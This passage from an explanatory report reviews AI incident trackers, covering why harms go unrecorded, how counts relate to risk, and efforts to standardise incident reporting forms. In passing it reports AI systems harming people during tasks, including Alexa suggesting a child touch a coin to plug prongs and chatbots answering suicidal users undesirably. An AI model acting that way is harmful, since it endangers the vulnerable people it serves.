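A harm can go unrecorded at any of these points. Their example is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. A rejected applicant sees only the rejection, and may not know that software was involved. Nobody affected can afford to sue, no journalist investigates, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the pattern, so the harm never appears in a tracker.

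Losses compound across the stages. If 70% of the harms that reached each of the six stages passed it, about 12% would be recorded. If half passed each time, fewer than 2% would be. These pass rates are invented, but they show why a database can miss most harms even if no single stage seems especially bad.

Trackers are most likely to record harms that are sudden, dramatic and obviously due to AI, and whose victims speak English and can draw public attention, such as a fatal robotaxi crash that a regulator investigates. Biased decisions that people challenge in court have a moderate chance of being recorded, as do incidents related to terrorism, which governments may suppress for security reasons. Slow or widely spread harms are least likely to be recorded, particularly when they affect poor or remote communities.

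Companies seldom report AI incidents themselves. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched 1,901 incidents with the US securities filings of the companies that had provided or deployed the AI. The companies had reported only 33 of the incidents, or 1.7%. Securities law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, so the low rate is perhaps unsurprising, but it leaves the trackers dependent on journalists.

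### Does a multilingual feed correct the English-language skew?

Stanford HAI says that the AIID's coverage is skewed towards English-language media and prominent incidents. This matters a good deal for fraud, because scammers adapt the same basic scheme to each country by using a familiar local face or institution. The AI Incident Database (2026) cites this adaptation as one reason its record needs reporting from outside the English-speaking world.

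AIM's multilingual news feed corrects part of the skew. The entries for 10 November 2026 include fake influencers promoting scams in Serbia, a WhatsApp fraud in Türkiye and a leak of 189 people's photos in South Korea.

But translation helps only with stories that the press has published. The OECD draws on "reputable international news outlets", so AIM will still miss harms in places where few such outlets operate, or where journalists can't safely report on the government's use of AI. The OECD plans to add court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities, which could bring in some cases that newspapers ignored.

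National media also differ in what they find newsworthy. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared coverage of AI risks in six countries. The category that includes environmental harm appeared in 45% of the 206 South African articles sampled but only 25% of the 266 Israeli ones. These samples are small, but differences like this would carry over into any tracker built from the news, so a country's mix of incidents in AIM partly reflects its editors' interests.

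Allmendinger and colleagues took about two thirds of the incidents in their merged collection from AIM, but they still list the over-representation of large, English-speaking companies and other AI organisations as a limitation. They don't measure the skew, so it could be smaller than in the AIID alone.

The AIID can cover a subject in more depth than an automated feed. At least 15 of the 148 records in the summer batch concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports of manipulated election videos and then worked backwards through the local coverage. Atherton warns that the cluster reflects where an editor looked, not how common such harms are in Kosovo. A map of AIID incidents would still make the country look unusually dangerous.

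### What the AIAAIC Repository adds

*From Incidents to Insights* treats the AIID as representative of the core data in both the AIID and the AIAAIC, since each relies mainly on news and trade media. However, the merged collection suggests that the AIAAIC adds a fair amount to the AIID.

Allmendinger and colleagues took records from the AIID, the AIAAIC and AIM in early September 2026, removed AIM's hazards, and merged records of the same event, including later lawsuits and investigations. This left 9,001 incidents since 2016, with 2,872 from the AIID and AIAAIC combined and 6,129 from AIM alone. They don't give separate counts for the AIID and AIAAIC. But the AIID's numbering had reached only 1828 by mid-November, so even if all its records were included, more than 1,000 of the 2,872 incidents must have come from the AIAAIC alone.

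That is a substantial addition, though some of it may reflect the AIAAIC's wider scope. The researchers describe checking that AIM's records involved actual harm and that AI contributed to it, but they don't describe checking records from the other two databases. Some of the 1,000 could therefore be controversies, or cases of simple automation that the AIID would reject.

AIM shrank considerably in these figures too, as it did in the self-harm comparison. It had 9,218 entries labelled as incidents by about May 2026, but only 6,129 incidents attributed to it remained after the screening and merging in September. Some of the others were absorbed because the AIID or AIAAIC already had them. The 6,129 that remained are still more than twice the other two collections combined, so duplication doesn't fully explain AIM's lead. AIM may add least on subjects like chatbot suicides, which the English-language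 press covers heavily, and most on local stories elsewhere.

This depends on how well duplicates were merged. Allmendinger and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to code the incidents, and its labels agreed closely with a human's on a sample of 100 (kappa = 0.92). The score covers labels such as the type of risk, so it doesn't show how many duplicates remain.

### Why a rising count need not mean a rising risk

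The AIID has grown quickly for several years. Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, wrote that its reports of incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that 2025 had overtaken 2024 by October. Three things could cause such a rise: people may use AI more, each use may be more harmful, or a larger share of the harm may be recorded. As a simplified formula,

$$N = E \times h \times r$$

where $N$ is the number of recorded incidents, $E$ is exposure (the amount of use that gives the harm a chance to occur), $h$ is the harm per unit of exposure and $r$ is the share of harms that get recorded. The AIID's count rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025. If exposure had tripled over that time and $r$ had stayed the same, $h$ would have fallen by almost half.

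For their self-harm question, Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the number of relevant conversations tripled, from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. They started from the number of Americans using chatbots each week, which they put at 34 million in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and the researchers applied that rate to all chatbots.

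They then estimated how many of those conversations went badly. Based on OpenAI's tests of its own models, they assumed that 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gave 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Harm grew about 1.7-fold and exposure threefold, so harm per conversation fell by over 40%, while AIM's matching entries rose almost tenfold.

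The estimate is rough. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of bad responses, so the whole improvement comes from OpenAI's figures. Those figures are for deliberately challenging conversations with ChatGPT and may not apply to ordinary conversations or to companion apps popular with teenagers. Allowing for uncertainty, the researchers gave a 59% weight to use rising while harm per use fell, 10% to both rising, and 32% to "unclassifiable".

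*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) describes a model that applies similar reasoning to AIID data. For self-driving cars, it measures exposure by the autonomous miles recorded by California's motor vehicle department. It also adjusts for reporting delays and uses Google search trends to help distinguish changes in risk from surges of public attention. Miles driven are a sensible denominator for crashes, but for deepfakes the model uses the number of stars that users of the code-sharing site GitHub have given the main open-source tools. This is a much weaker measure because one person with one tool can make thousands of fakes.

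The OECD instead divides the number of incidents by the volume of all AI news. According to AIM's home page, incidents have "gone down as a share of all AI news", even though they seem to be getting more attention. In a conference presentation in January, the OECD (2026) described the share as stable while the number of incidents rose. Either way, AIM's count has grown no faster than AI news overall, which is a good reason not to treat its rise as evidence of growing danger.

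A fall in incidents as a share of AI news isn't evidence that AI is getting safer, because the amount of AI news doesn't measure how much people use AI. The news also covers funding rounds, product launches and political speeches. If coverage of investment doubled, the share of incidents would fall even if people were no safer.

Mengesha and colleagues suggest that comparing two periods can help, because a constant bias will cancel out. But the trackers' biases have changed over time. The OECD replaced AIM's classifier in late 2024, and an AIID editor can add a dozen cases from one country in a single research project.

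They also argue that flawed counts can still be useful as lower bounds. They think so much harm goes unreported that even a database that counts some incidents twice probably understates most kinds of harm. This is plausible for self-harm, which has 77 entries compared with an estimated 4 million bad conversations. It is less plausible for rare and conspicuous harms, such as deaths in robotaxi crashes. The press will nearly always report these, so if one death produces three entries, the count can exceed the true number.

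Lower bounds for two years don't establish a trend. If at least 233 incidents happened in 2024 and at least 362 in 2025, the true number could still have fallen, for example from 5,000 to 4,000.

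## Attempts to make the records compatible

A combined collection could cover more than any single tracker, because each contains events that the others miss. To build one without counting events twice, the trackers would need four things in common:

- definitions, so that "incident" means the same thing in every record;
- fields, such as the date, the AI system and the people affected;
- categories for sorting harms and causes;
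- a way to tell that two records describe the same event.

Most of the progress so far has been in making the records' fields compatible. The trackers still use different definitions and categories, and they have no common way to identify an event.

### The OECD's common reporting framework

In February 2025 the OECD published a list of 29 criteria, or pieces of information, for an incident report. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, drew 88 candidates from AIM, the AIID, the OECD's portal on product recalls and its scheme for classifying AI systems. They kept the ten that appeared in at least three of the four sources, such as the country and the people affected, and added 19 that they considered important, such as details about the submitter and the amount of harm.

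Perset and colleagues used two taxonomies from the AIID. One, by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes harms using 70 criteria. The other, called Goals, Methods and Failures, uses 18 criteria to describe what a system was for, how it worked and why it failed. Perset and colleagues also acknowledge contributions from experts including Sean McGregor, the AIID's founder.

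Only seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory: the title, the description, the AI system's link to the incident, the submitter's details, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The date, the country, the system's name and its developer are optional. This makes the form easier to complete, since a victim may not know who made the system. But a researcher would most need those details to match two records.

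The severity field offers hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster, so submitters can use the form to report both incidents and hazards. However, two submitters may choose different options for the same event.

The OECD planned to test the framework by letting the public submit incidents to AIM. Public submissions had not opened by 2 December 2026, when the OECD still described the process as "currently being developed". For now, AIM applies some of the framework's criteria to its news-based entries, using a language model to fill in those fields from articles. This can show whether the fields suit press coverage, but not whether witnesses such as nurses or engineers could complete them.

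### Competing forms and the standards work

*Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) proposes its own form for recording infrastructure incidents, and CSET has published a set of standard components for mandatory incident reports.

Sidhu and colleagues compared the OECD's form with CSET's and with the European Commission's template for serious incidents. The Commission asks when an incident began, when it ended and when someone detected it, whereas the OECD asks only for the first known occurrence. The Commission also asks for a product's serial or batch number and leaves the root cause for a later report. The OECD asks more about how people were using the system and offers fixed categories of cause from the start.

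The forms differ partly because they serve different purposes. A regulator opening an investigation has to find the product, while a researcher looking for patterns needs comparable answers across many cases. The forms may still converge somewhat, since the European Commission intends to align its monitoring with AIM and the OECD framework, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*.

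McGregor (2026) recounts in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that the framework also led to work at two standards bodies, the European organisation ETSI and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ETSI finished first. Its *AI Common Incident Expression (AICIE) Common Container*, published in March 2026, turns the 29 criteria into a record that computers can exchange. The record keeps the same seven mandatory fields and adds a version number.

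This first version has mistakes, all of which ETSI could easily fix. Its severity list includes "incident" twice and leaves out "disaster", and its list of AI tasks omits content generation, the category that would cover most deepfakes. Submitters can type in a missing option, but they may word it differently. The published code also lacks some commas, so standard software would reject it.

A companion document, ETSI's *AI Common Incident Expression (AICIE) Global Framework* (2026), specifies a directory where trackers can list their names, addresses and contact details. The directory would help people find collections of incidents, but it would not help them match records between collections.

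ISO's work will take longer. In spring 2025, the OECD asked a joint committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission to turn the framework into an international standard, according to *Role of ISO/IEC 25870* by Garris, who edits the standard. Garris describes a working draft with 36 data elements and a target date of October 2027. In June 2026, ISO's *Data elements for reporting AI system incidents* still listed the project at an early stage. BSI's *Common reporting framework for AI incidents* says the work is starting now because countries would otherwise develop separate forms, which would be much harder to align later.

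The ISO draft is meant to stay compatible with the OECD's fields, but it defines an AI incident as an event that "results or can result in harm" and explicitly includes near misses, which the OECD classes as hazards. The draft does not specify which incidents people must report, or to whom.

### One near-harm record in the OECD's fields

In December 2021, Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, suggested that a ten-year-old girl touch a coin to the exposed prongs of a half-inserted plug. Her mother intervened, and nobody was hurt. McGregor and Kathrin Grosse list the AIID's record of this event in a post on the OECD's website, *Safety and security are not the same* (2025). Under the AIID's current rules, the event should count as near harm because a person, rather than Alexa, prevented the harm.

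The table shows how the record would probably fit the OECD's framework.

| OECD field | Entry | What happens to the information |
|---|---|---|
| Title, description, supporting material | The AIID's title, summary and linked reports | Transfers |
| AI system and developer | Alexa, Amazon | Transfers |
| Affected stakeholders | Children | Transfers |
| System's link to the incident | Direct cause | An editor has to choose |
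| Type of harm | Physical | Transfers, but the harm never happened |
| Severity | Hazard | "Near harm" disappears as a category |
| Action taken | Prevention | Could mean the mother's action or Amazon's later fix |
| Submitter's details | Whoever reported it to the AIID | May be missing |
| AIID incident number | No field | Survives only as free text |

The most serious loss is in the severity field, where the AIID's "near harms" and "issues" both become "hazards". Someone converting the records back couldn't tell from this field whether a hazard was a child about to touch a live plug or a paper about a possible attack. The description can make the difference clear, but a researcher can't filter thousands of records by a detail that appears only in free text.

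The OECD's form also has no field for how certain a claim is. A title could still include the AIID's "allegedly", but the form has no place for the "known" or "potential" marking that the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy gives each label. The submitter field is mandatory, yet about 16% of the AIID submissions that Mengesha and colleagues counted were anonymous.

### Several taxonomies for one set of records

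The AIID hosts the CSET, MIT, and Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomies. Its editors don't require a single taxonomy because, as Sidhu and colleagues explain, they assume reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. In the Alexa case, an engineer might want to know why the assistant repeated a dangerous suggestion, while a child-safety regulator might care more about who was at risk. A taxonomy designed for one of them would be less useful to the other.

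Sidhu and colleagues therefore argue that governments will eventually have to reconcile conflicting definitions, which cause trouble because they determine legal duties. Taxonomies can coexist, in their view, because people use them to answer different questions.

This seems right for a single database, but comparing several requires at least one taxonomy that covers all of them. Sidhu and colleagues accept that analyzing broad trends requires common categories. The two positions are compatible because researchers can use any number of taxonomies, provided they apply each one to every record they compare.

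Even within the AI Incident Database (AIID), no taxonomy covers every incident. The database's *MIT* page shows automated labels for 988 incidents, a little over half the number in the database by mid-November 2026.

The MIT Tracker is still the best working example of one project reusing another's data, and the AIID hosts some of the tracker's labels in return. Every label belongs to an incident that the AIID had already defined, so the two projects didn't need to agree on a definition or match separate records. This approach wouldn't work for merging the AIID with AIM, because AIM has its own incidents.

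Mengesha and colleagues offer a way to compare collections without requiring them to use the same categories. They write a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. A language model then checks each record against the question. For self-driving injuries, the model's average agreement with human raters on which records matched was 0.69 (kappa), compared with 0.56 among the raters themselves. For chatbots, the figures were 0.81 and 0.68.

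Only three people rated the first set and four the second, and the researchers suspect that one rater may have seen the model's answers. Still, the method is promising because it needs no permanent taxonomy, and researchers can use it to ask new questions about existing records.

### Access to the data

Both approaches require access to the records. The AIID offers its complete database for download, and Mengesha and colleagues' tool uses a copy with 1,405 incidents and 6,787 reports. AIM lets users export search results, but in 2026 researchers could reportedly export only 100 at a time, so copying its 19,533 entries would take 196 exports.

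Large studies are still possible despite this, and Allmendinger and colleagues included thousands of AIM's incidents in their merged collection. But such studies take longer to repeat, and because the OECD is relabelling old entries, anyone checking a result needs a copy of the data from the same date. Mengesha and colleagues consulted 42 people who work on AI risk, whose most common request outside the project's own aims was for more data and better ways to filter it.

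Permission to republish is a separate problem. The OECD says it cannot grant rights to the news articles in AIM, so a merged database could safely keep links and its own labels but might need publishers' permission to include the articles' text. AIAAIC's spreadsheet is public, but that alone doesn't give anyone the right to republish its entries.

### Matching records of the same event

Computer security largely solved the problem of matching records across databases by giving software flaws shared CVE numbers. AI incidents have no equivalent, and AIM and the AIID each use their own numbers. None of the OECD's 29 criteria is an incident number. ETSI's documents define a unique identifier for AI incidents, but neither of ETSI's record formats has a field for it. AIM checks new entries for duplicates only against its own records.

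Researchers therefore have to match records by details such as the date, place and AI system. This would be easy for the Alexa case, which involved a famous product and an unusual suggestion. It is much harder for deepfake scams, where the tool is often unknown and many victims have similar stories. AIM and the AIID also date their records differently, so the same incident can have a different date in each.

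A shared number would not be enough, because the trackers would also have to agree on where an event begins and ends, and they could reasonably differ on cases like the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. A more modest solution would be for trackers to link each record to related records elsewhere and note whether those describe the same event or part of it. They could do this without agreeing on a definition or creating a central authority.

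### Why a federated system has not appeared

McGregor hoped for a federated system, in which companies, governments and others would keep their own collections and share the data. The Responsible AI Collaborative's name reflects that plan. In June 2026, eight years after starting work on the database, McGregor wrote that this system "has not materialized in the way we hoped".

McGregor identifies legal liability as the main obstacle for companies. A company that investigates how its product hurt someone creates a document that the victim's lawyers may be able to obtain, so the companies that know most about a failure have a strong reason not to write it down. McGregor points to a March 2026 trial over social media addiction in which a jury found Meta and Google liable, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits waiting.

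Governments have long shared information about security flaws, and companies generally see this as in their interest. A public list of harms is politically harder because it could help people sue powerful companies. McGregor notes that even the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's authority to publish data on dangerous products remains contested, and software has never faced comparable scrutiny.

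Liability is a plausible explanation for companies' silence, and it fits with how rarely they mention AI incidents in securities filings. But it doesn't explain why AIM, the AIID and the AIAAIC Repository lack a common incident number. All three work mainly from public sources, so they could adopt one without any company's cooperation. Even a perfect common form wouldn't give companies a reason to fill it in.

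McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing liability. This might make products safer, but it would add little to the public record. McGregor advises governments to begin with AI security incidents, where sharing is already a habit, and expand later. A bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define the kinds of incident and create a path to federal reporting.

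Starting with security would require changes to the OECD's form. McGregor and Grosse point out that it has no fields for how easily an attacker could repeat an attack or how widely the weakness is known. Security teams need this information to decide whether to publish a flaw or keep it secret until developers have fixed it. McGregor and Grosse suggest adding fields that apply only to security incidents, or handling those incidents separately while keeping the common fields. They warn against requiring the extra details for every incident, because many harms involve no attacker.
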